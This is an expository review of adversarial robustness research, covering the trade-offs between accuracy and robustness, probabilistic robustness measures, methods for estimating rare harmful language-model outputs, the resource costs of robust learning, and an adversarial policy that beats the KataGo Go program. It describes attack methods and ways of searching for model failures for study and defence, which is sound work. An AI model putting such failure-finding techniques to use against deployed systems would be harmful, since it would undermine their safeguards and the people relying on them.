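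The correct function is a staircase, flat around every whole number and rising between them. It is both accurate and robust, because no allowed change alters the correct prediction. But a straight line through the whole numbers is much simpler and is wrong only near the rare inputs between them.

Ordinary training with a penalty on complicated functions finds the straight line from a few examples, and the line also predicts well at whole numbers missing from the sample. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training example, which requires a more complicated curve that predicts badly where examples are missing. The adversarially trained function therefore does worse on unaltered inputs when there are only 40 training examples. With 25,000, the sample includes every whole number, and adversarial training does better because it also teaches the correct values at the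 rare inputs.

Both kinds of training solve a convex problem here, so neither can get stuck at a poor solution. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the shortage of data, and it also depends on the shape of the correct function. When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a flat line, which is both simple and robust, adversarial training helped at every sample size.

They argue that CIFAR-10 resembles the staircase. An adversarially trained network classified every training photograph correctly, even under attack, so it was evidently large enough to fit the training set robustly. But it generalised poorly, misclassifying many test photographs. This result doesn't rule out a conflict in the underlying distribution, because a large enough network can robustly fit any finite set of well-separated photographs, even if other photographs of different classes lie much closer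 together.

Raghunathan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. The gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the subsets grew, and they extrapolate that enough data would close it. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a gap that widened with more data. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found adversarially trained networks more accurate than ordinary ones. They attribute the disagreement with Tsipras and colleagues to the different starting weights they used, which led to better optimisation. Whether the gap narrows or widens may therefore depend as much on details of training as on the data.

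If limited data cause the conflict, unlabelled examples might help, since they are cheaper to collect. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which a developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples, uses it to label a larger unlabelled set, and then trains a new model adversarially on both sets. On the staircase, 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the accuracy loss. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite work by Carmon and colleagues in which this method raised both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

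*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses the method for linear regression. In this setting, the method is limited to models that fit every labelled example exactly and give the same prediction after any allowed change to the input. It selects the one whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's across the whole input distribution.

Self-training cannot increase the standard error if the labels have no noise and the correct model is itself robust. We can see why by treating each model as a point, where the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the models' predictions. The permitted models form a flat surface that contains the correct model, and self-training moves from the ordinary model to the nearest point on that surface. If the ordinary model is at distance 5 from the correct one and distance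 4 from the surface, then by Pythagoras' theorem the new model is at distance 3 from the correct one, and the squared error falls from 25 to 9. At worst, the ordinary model is already on the surface and the error stays the same.

The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data, enough to know the distribution of inputs exactly. It also assumes that the correct model is robust, so it doesn't help with tasks where accuracy and robustness really conflict.

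### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) showed in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra data can make adversarially trained models fall further behind ordinary ones. They studied a linear classifier, with a limit on the size of each weight, that separates two classes with normally distributed features. Their loss falls in proportion to the classifier's score for the correct label.

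With this loss, an adversarially trained classifier gives weight to a feature only if the feature's average value in the training set, after multiplying by the label, is larger than the adversary's limit. Suppose the true average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. The chance that the classifier gives the feature weight in the correct direction is then as follows:

| Training examples | Adversary's limit 0.8 | Adversary's limit 1.2 |
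|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 42% |
| 100 | 84% | 16% |
| 2,500 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

When the limit is 1.2, a small sample sometimes makes the feature look strong enough to survive an attack. A large sample shows that it is too weak, so adversarial training discards it. Ordinary training keeps using the feature and learns its direction more reliably as the data increase, so the gap between the two classifiers keeps growing. When the limit is 0.8, both classifiers eventually use the feature, and the gap closes.

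Even with a weak adversary, the gap grows before it shrinks. Chen and colleagues calculated that for features with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, like the weak features in the previous section, the gap widens up to at least 1,600 training examples if the adversary's limit is half the mean, and up to at least 10,000 if the limit is 99% of the mean. A researcher who saw the gap widen over a limited range of sample sizes could not tell whether it would keep widening.

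*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies the adversarially trained model's own standard loss instead of the gap. More data always lower this loss if the adversary is weak, and raise it if the adversary is strong, except perhaps at the very start. For adversaries of medium strength, the loss can fall, rise and then fall again as data are added. These results concern simple models, and Chen and colleagues' loss measures the size of the score rather than the share of correct answers, so the sample sizes do not carry over to image networks.

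### Conflicts that remain with infinite data

No amount of data removes the conflict that Dobriban and colleagues proved for two normally distributed classes of unequal size. They also studied three overlapping classes, where the classifier with the lowest adversarial error may never use the middle label. Suppose the classes have means of −1, 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 1, and shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. If the adversary can move each input by 0.5, the results are:

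| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 60.2% | 39.3% |
| Answers only with an outer class, by sign | 58.9% | 48.4% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives the middle label only to inputs between about −0.35 and 0.35. An adversary can push any of these inputs out of that range, so the label adds no robust accuracy. Dropping the label makes the two outer classes easier to defend, but the classifier then misclassifies every member of the middle class.

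Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied an adversary with a limit on the average movement across all examples, who can therefore move some much farther than others. For linear regression with weights θ, they showed that

adversarial risk = ( √(standard risk) + ε·‖θ‖ )²

where ε is the adversary's limit and ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights. Smaller weights reduce the damage from an attack, but the most accurate weights may be large. Suppose that y = 2x plus noise, that x and the noise both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that ε is 0.5. The correct weight of 2 has a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 4. A weight of 1.42 lowers the adversarial risk to 3.48 but raises the standard risk to 1.34.

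Mehrabi and colleagues found that the trade-off disappears for linear classifiers on a mixture of two normally distributed classes if the adversary's limit is measured in straight-line distance. This is consistent with Dobriban and colleagues' result for classes of equal size.

All these conflicts depend on scoring the altered input against the original label or value. In the regression example, the correct prediction changes whenever x changes, so a model that predicts correctly for the new x is still counted as wrong. On the staircase, the correct prediction stays the same after every allowed change, so the two goals are compatible once there is enough data. To tell which of these cases photographs resemble, we would need to know how often an allowed change can move a photograph across the true class boundary.

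### How close photographs lie to the true boundary

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, defined a quantity called the margin rate. For an adversary who can move inputs by up to r, it is the probability that a random input lies within r of a place where the Bayes-optimal answer changes. They proved that if the margin rate is at most m, the classifier with the lowest adversarial error has a standard error at most m above the minimum.

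For CIFAR-10, this could distinguish an unavoidable conflict from a shortage of data. In figures quoted by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training at the usual limit lowered standard accuracy by about eight percentage points. If only 1% of such photographs are close enough to the true boundary for the adversary to push them across it, robustness need not reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point, and most of the loss must come from limited data or imperfect training. If 20% are that close, an unavoidable conflict could account for the whole loss, though a high margin rate would not prove that it does.

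A fixed limit that is only slightly too large can make robust classification impossible. Suppose half of the examples are at −0.1 with one label and half are at 0.1 with the other. With a limit just below 0.1, a threshold at 0 is accurate and robust. With a limit of 0.101, the adversary can move examples of both classes to the same point, so no classifier can have an adversarial error below 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves that minimum, although it gets half of the unaltered examples wrong.

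Chowdhury and Urner therefore propose a limit that varies from one example to another. For each training example, a developer finds the nearest example of a different class and requires the model to give the same answer for any input within half that distance. An example 0.2 away from the other class gets a limit of 0.1, while one that is 1.1 away gets 0.55. The regions for different classes never overlap, so the requirements don't contradict each other, but an attacker has no reason to stay within these limits. Chowdhury and Urner proved that training on these enlarged regions preserves accuracy for a simple method that copies the label of the nearest example, provided there is enough data and the input fully determines the label. They tested neural networks only on small synthetic data sets.

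For photographs, the best evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which measured the distances between images of different classes in four data sets. In all four, these distances were much larger than the perturbations that experiments normally use. The paper proves that, with this separation, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust on those images. One such classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image. If images of different classes are at least 2r apart, moving an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. The paper also presents neural networks that achieve high accuracy and robustness on some of the data sets, as a proof of concept.

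This is good evidence that the photographs in these collections do not force a trade-off at the usual limits, though larger limits may. Suggala and colleagues cite a study with human participants which suggests that CIFAR-10 fails the margin condition when each pixel can change by more than 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255.

However, classes can be much closer together in the full distribution than in a sample. In Gilmer and colleagues' random sample from the inner sphere, even the closest points were far apart, although the sphere contains points arbitrarily close to each other. Similarly, two photographs of different classes could be nearly identical without both appearing in a data set. The measurements therefore do not give the margin rate, which depends on every photograph the distribution could produce and its correct label.

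A wide separation would show that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a theorem about this, called No Free Robustness, which describes a family of distributions. Each distribution has a perfectly robust classifier, and a learning algorithm can always find a linear classifier with perfect standard accuracy.

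A robust classifier can be much harder to learn than a standard one. Suppose each input has 30 coordinates equal to −1 or 1, and one small coordinate whose sign is the label. Suppose also that an arbitrary rule determines the same label from the other 30 coordinates, with a label assigned to each of their roughly one billion combinations. A classifier that uses the small coordinate is always right until an adversary reverses its sign. A robust classifier has to use the arbitrary rule instead. A million training examples would reveal the labels of at most 0.1% of the combinations, and the learner could only guess the rest.

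## Goals between the average and the worst case

In the No Free Robustness example, an adversary who can reverse the sign of the small coordinate forces the learner to memorise about a billion arbitrary labels. Suppose that coordinate is 0.10 in size and the adversary can change it by up to 0.11. A classifier that relies on the coordinate is easy to learn, and a random change within that range reverses the sign only about 4.5% of the time. The classifier's adversarial error is still 100%, because the adversary can always choose a change that reverses the sign.

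Some researchers think developers don't have to choose between the average and the worst case. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) write that critics find worst-case robustness too narrow a goal and average-case performance not robust enough, so people very likely want "something in the middle". Kolter, one of the paper's four authors, also co-presented the needle-in-a-haystack tutorial.

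### Ways to measure the middle

Unlike adversarial risk, intermediate goals require a probability distribution over the changes in Δ, usually one that makes every allowed change equally likely. The loss on a photograph then depends on which change is drawn, and each goal summarises the resulting distribution of losses as one number before averaging over photographs.

Rice and colleagues use a family of norms:

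q-norm loss = ( E over δ of [ loss(x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q)

The q-norm of the loss over random changes to an input equals the average loss when q = 1. As q increases, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum counts, as in adversarial risk.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, let the developer choose a tolerance ρ, such as 1%. They ignore the most harmful changes up to that share and use the highest loss among the rest as the score. If the loss measures errors and ρ is 1%, a photograph counts as an error only when more than 1% of the changes make the classifier wrong.

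Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes. It is never lower than the probabilistic score with the same ρ. Robey and colleagues train with it because it is easier to minimise.

These measures can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose a photograph can be changed in 1,000 equally likely ways. Classifier A has a loss of 0.1 on 995 of the changed photographs and 10 on the other five, while classifier B has a loss of 0.5 on all 1,000.

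| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (q = 1) | 0.15 | 0.50 | A |
| q = 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | B |
| q = 10 | 5.89 | 0.50 | B |
| Probabilistic, tolerance 1% | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Probabilistic, tolerance 0.1% | 10.00 | 0.50 | B |
| Average of the worst 1% | 5.05 | 0.50 | B |
| Maximum | 10.00 | 0.50 | B |

With a tolerance of 1%, A's five failures don't affect the probabilistic score, however bad they are. The average of the worst 1% covers ten changes, including those five, so B scores better on it.

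Rice and colleagues found similar reversals in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They allowed changes of up to 0.03 per pixel and estimated the loss at several values of q:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

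The ordinary network does better than the adversarially trained one at q = 1 and worse at q = 10. The network trained on random changes still does better than the adversarially trained one at q = 10, but does worse at q = 100.

The rarer the failures, the larger q must be for them to affect the score. If the loss is L on a share p of changes and zero on the rest, the q-norm is L × p^(1/q). A loss of 10 on one change in a million gives 0.00001 at q = 1 and 2.5 at q = 10. In the earlier linear example with 10,000 inputs, harmful changes made up at most e^-200 of the total. A loss of 10 on a share that small gives a score of almost zero at q = 10, and q must be about 200 to raise it to 3.7. A developer who wants such rare failures to count is in practice asking for worst-case robustness.

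### What a developer gains by ignoring rare changes

Robey and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes in high dimensions, ignoring even a tiny share of the most harmful changes nearly removes the extra error that comes from requiring robustness. Take two equally common classes in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres and misclassifies 2.3% of unchanged points. If an adversary can move each point an l2 distance of 1, the adversarial error is 15.9%. Ignoring the most harmful millionth of these changes lowers the error to about 2.5%, because random changes hardly ever move a point more than 0.05 towards the boundary.

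The tolerance only excludes the changes that an attacker would use. It does not produce a more robust classifier, because the same boundary is optimal on all three measures here.

Robey and colleagues proved that for any tolerance ρ, however small, there is a family of classifiers for which probabilistic robustness needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Adversarial learning on the same family needs a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, so about twice as many for a tolerance of one in a million as for one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't show that neural networks are such a family. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) shows that relaxing the adversarial loss does not always make learning easier. Under some natural relaxations, there are families simple enough for ordinary learning that no learner can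 learn if it must choose its answer from the family. Many relaxations that vary smoothly avoid this problem.

For photographs, Robey and colleagues trained networks on the average of the worst losses among randomly drawn changes. They compared this with other methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Correct under at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under attack |
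|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On random changes | 94.21% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| On the worst random changes | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Training on the worst random changes gave the best result in the third column and lowered standard accuracy by only about half a percentage point. But under attack, that network misclassified almost every photograph, because it had been trained only on random draws. Smaller tolerances improved accuracy under attack but lowered standard accuracy.

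Mu and Lim (2025) object in *Get Global Guarantees* that Robey and colleagues tested each image with only 100 random changes. If 1% of all changes to an image caused errors, a network would still get all 100 right 37% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more at the usual 5% significance level takes 299 correct answers in a row.

Mu and Lim run an exact statistical test on each image and combine the results into bounds on what they call tower robustness, the probability that the model correctly classifies a random example after a random allowed change. If at least 99% of changes are harmless for 95% of images, tower robustness is at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. The published bounds also allow for mistakes in the tests. On CIFAR-10, the lower bound was over 90.6% for Robey and colleagues' method and slightly above 80% for adversarial training.

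The bounds let researchers compare models without agreeing on a tolerance. But tower robustness is still an average. Mu and Lim show that it equals ordinary accuracy on a data distribution blurred by random changes. The guarantee is "global" in that it covers the whole distribution, but it does not cover every change. The method with the highest guarantee reached 0.71% accuracy under attack in Robey and colleagues' experiment.

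### When one in a million matters

A tolerance of 1% allows 10,000 failures in a million random trials, which is far too many for some systems. Even a failure with a probability of one in a million is likely to occur if there are enough independent trials. The chance of at least one failure in a million trials is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and after three million trials it is about 95%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would have a 63% chance of a one-in-a-billion failure within ten days. For a wrong photo label this hardly matters. But Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that some failures would be unacceptable even once, and that a system may receive many more inputs in use than it did in training.

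These calculations assume that nobody is looking for the failure. An attacker who can follow the gradient may find a one-in-a-million failure in a few steps.

Not every rare failure is easy to find, though. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a string of bits that looks random. If the model failed only when the first 30 bits of the hash were zero, it would fail on about one input in a billion, and an attacker would need about a billion attempts to find such an input. The probability that a model fails on a random input therefore doesn't determine how hard its failures are to find by searching.

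### Estimating failures too rare to sample

It takes about three million random trials without a failure to confirm that failures are rarer than one in a million. Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, looked for methods that need less computation and tested them on small language models. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. The task was to estimate how often a given token would get the highest score on inputs drawn from a specified distribution.

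They used three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then chose 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 model runs, so even the most common of these outputs would appear less than once on average in plain random sampling.

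Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights each draw to correct for the change. For example, if an input has a true probability of one in ten million but the method draws it half the time, each draw gets a weight of two in ten million. One method uses gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, using a procedure adapted from an attack on language models.

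Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the rare output. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, avoids this by working with the model's internal activations. It splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recordings give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

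Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than fitting a normal distribution to the scores. That last method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But many estimates were zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule could not handle. Before scoring, they therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know in practice.

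Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions, with a scoring rule that accepts estimates of zero. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that nine steps with a probability of one in ten each give a combined probability of one in a billion. This method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token.

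The best method depends on how heavily each kind of mistake is penalised. Wu and Hilton's rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under this rule, quadratic logit decomposition did better than Parulekar and Liu's method because it usually overestimated. When the penalties were roughly equal, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

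In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict failures in use from a smaller evaluation. For each query, they consider the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output if asked repeatedly. They then use extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave, to forecast how high these probabilities will get across many more queries. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test queries score above 1 on some scale of risk, ten score above 2 and one scores above 3. If the pattern continues, about one query in a million will score above 6.

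Jones and colleagues could predict how often queries would exceed a risk threshold even when no query in the evaluation had exceeded it. Their forecasts depended heavily on the shape they assumed for the tail of the distribution. A log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the most extreme values, which led to extreme underestimates of how often they would occur. A Gumbel tail, a standard shape in extreme value theory, gave much better forecasts. Any such extrapolation also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

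Wu and Hilton's experiments covered only single tokens, but the outputs that worry developers are usually longer. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that estimates the probability of a complete harmful response to a fixed query. The method alters the model's activations to make misbehaviour more likely, then corrects for the alteration by importance sampling. This takes far fewer samples than random sampling from the original model.

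### Inputs that someone looks for

An accurate estimate of how often a model fails on random inputs doesn't predict whether it will fail on an input that someone searches for. A spammer who finds one message that gets past a filter can send it a million times, however improbable it was given last year's mail. Robey and colleagues' network, for example, withstood at least 99% of random changes on most photographs but almost no attacks.

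Many systems, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs, face no adversary searching for their failures. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by ten percentage points, mostly to prevent errors that would almost never occur in such a program. An intermediate goal is the better choice for these systems, as long as nothing around them, including another AI system, starts searching for their failures.

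The distribution of changes also has to be realistic. Photographs vary less through independent shifts in each pixel than through changes in angle and framing, and the gap between average and worst case may be smaller for such changes. Rice and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping. At q = 1,000, where the estimate is close to the largest loss in the sample, 500 random changes per image gave an estimate of 3.87, compared with 5.63 for the worst changes they found. For pixel changes, 500 random draws gave 1.22, compared with 18.14 under attack. Random testing can therefore come fairly close to the worst case when only a few quantities vary, but not when every pixel can change independently.

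## What it takes to learn robustness, and whether ordinary progress supplies it

If robustness is a separate goal from accuracy, it should require more data, more computation or a larger model, and a model that gets better on average should not automatically become robust. Theorists have proved that robustness needs more resources on some artificial tasks, and image networks seem to follow the same pattern. The best evidence on whether better average performance brings robustness comes from programs that play the board game Go better than any human.

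### One example or many

Schmidt and colleagues compared how many training examples the two goals need when each class is normally distributed. The classes have opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions, and an example with label y (1 or −1) is

x = y·θ + σ·noise

where the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation 1. The centre has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, and σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. They proved that a single training example is then enough for at least 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the resulting numbers as the weights of a linear classifier.

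Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. Each weight is the correct value plus an error of about 5, so 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. On a new example, the correct parts of the weights still add up to a score of about 10,000 for the right class. The errors multiply unrelated noise, so their contributions mostly cancel and shift the score by only about 2,600. Fewer than one example in 10,000 is misclassified.

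With an l-infinity limit of ε, the largest drop in the score is again ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, where the errors do not cancel. The sum is about 40,700, so with an ε of 0.5 the score falls by about 20,300, twice its original value. If the weights were exactly θ, the sum would be 10,000, the score would fall by only 5,000, and almost every example would still be classified correctly. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one example doesn't give the learner enough information to find it.

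Averaging several examples shrinks the errors in the weights. In the worked case, this gives:

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 0.6% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 78% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. In this setting, robust accuracy reaches 50% with about five examples. It would take about 48 if d were a million and σ grew as the theorem requires.

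No algorithm can avoid this growth, apart from a factor of log d. Schmidt and colleagues proved this by drawing the coordinates of θ from a normal distribution. A learner can compute a best guess for θ from the training examples, and an adversary with the same examples can compute the same guess. If no coordinate of the guess is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract it from every example of one class and add it to every example of the other. As far as the learner can tell, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can be expected to do better than 50%. The adversary doesn't need to know the classifier, so the same change works against every model trained on those examples, which may be another reason why attacks transfer.

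The number of extra training examples that robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are always exactly 1 or −1. A classifier can round each altered coordinate back to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough for both standard and robust accuracy. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

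### When computation is the obstacle

A learner may have enough data for robustness and still be unable to use it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued against a shortage of data with a simple procedure:

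1. List every classifier that might be the robust one.
2. Measure the adversarial error of each on the training examples.
3. Choose the classifier with the lowest error.

The number of examples this procedure needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for 2^d candidates, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But the procedure has to test every candidate, and when d is just 300, there are more candidates than atoms in the observable universe.

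Averaging is a shortcut in the two-class task above, but Bubeck and colleagues constructed another task in which a very broad range of algorithms has no shortcut. A simple linear classifier can separate the classes, but not robustly. The robust difference lies in a few hidden directions, where the classes are far apart but share many of their simple statistics with ordinary random noise. They proved that algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages, including gradient descent and support vector machines, would need a number of estimates that grows exponentially with d to learn a robust classifier.

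A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), replaced the restriction on algorithms with a standard assumption from cryptography. It describes a task in which a robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the examples, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if the assumption holds.

These results show that robust learning can be exponentially harder than ordinary learning, but they don't show that this is true for photographs. Lack of computing power can also limit the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes classifiers with adversarial examples that an attacker with realistic computing power would rarely find.

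### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Robustness may also take a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of l2 distance. If L is small, an adversary has to move an input a long way to change the output much. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved that a close fit to noisy labels requires, up to logarithmic and other factors,

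L ≥ √(n·d / p)

Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit needs about n × d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that would be about 47 million parameters. With only 60,000 parameters, the model's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how sharply its output can change with its input, would have to be about 28 times larger.

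The proof is easiest to follow for labels chosen by coin flip:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at most inputs, much as most of a sphere lies near its equator. The chance that one given function fits all n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions.
3. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

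The law applies only to models that fit the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid it by stopping training before the model fits that noise, which would also have kept Nakkiran's network robust. A large model can still be fragile, because the law gives a minimum size for robustness but doesn't guarantee that a model of that size will be robust. The law also concerns the fit to the training examples, and Bubeck and Sellke describe the relation between that fit and robustness on new examples as an open problem.

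They assumed that inputs are spread out roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped this assumption and could prove only that L is at least about √(n/p), without the factor of d. They also found that when n grows faster than exponentially with d, L cannot stay bounded in the worst case, however large the model. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several other assumptions, including that the training examples are independent.

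Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replaced the number of pixels with a guess at the number of ways images really vary. For MNIST, this gave an estimate of one to ten million parameters. In the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about one billion.

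A network well below this estimated size can still be fairly robust on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdvXL, a 2024 project, adversarially trained a network of about one billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network reached 83.9% standard accuracy and 71% robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 4/255. This result doesn't refute the law, because the law doesn't predict robust accuracy.

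### Data and scale on CIFAR-10

The shortage of data is easy to see on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network that, like Raghunathan and colleagues' network, fitted its training photographs robustly but did much worse on new ones. Its robust accuracy was about 50 percentage points lower on the new photographs, at 47%, although its standard accuracy on them was still about 87%.

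Unlabelled photographs have narrowed this gap, as in Carmon and colleagues' self-training work. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has since used hundreds of millions of synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Its best network reached 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255. The previous record for robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, was 71.07%. The paper measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than the projected gradient descent used in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network scored 45.8%.

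Another of their networks was trained only on synthetic images and still reached 71.7%. They also found that earlier researchers had used networks too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of one earlier record-holder reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation, compared with the record-holder's 70.69%.

To predict how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic data sets of different sizes and quality. For ideal synthetic images, they fitted the formula

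loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects E. Converted to accuracy, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation behind their best network. Nobody can be confident in an extrapolation that long, especially one based on a single family of network designs, but it does suggest that scale alone is an impractical route to robustness.

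The predicted ceiling may come partly from the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the ceiling. The team judged 727 of the photographs invalid because the attack had changed what they seemed to show. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example when a horse now looked like another animal. The rest no longer clearly showed anything.

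Without the invalid photographs, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human figures don't measure human robustness, because the attack was designed to fool the network and the three raters knew the project. They do show that the usual limit sometimes lets an adversary change the correct label. The 727 invalid photographs are about 7% of the test set, and the attack might have spoiled others if the network had not resisted it. On valid photographs, the network still trails the people by about 17 percentage points.

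### Superhuman Go programs

The dispute about labels does not arise in Go, because the rules determine who wins. A perfect player would also be perfectly robust, so strength and robustness do not conflict in principle. Go programs learn by playing millions of games against themselves, which one might expect to expose their weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opposing program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move.

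The adversary is a weak player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, a danger KataGo does not detect until too late. The same adversary won some games against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help. The weakness survived training because KataGo played only against itself and rarely faced this tactic. KataGo therefore became very strong on average without learning to handle a situation that an opponent can easily create.

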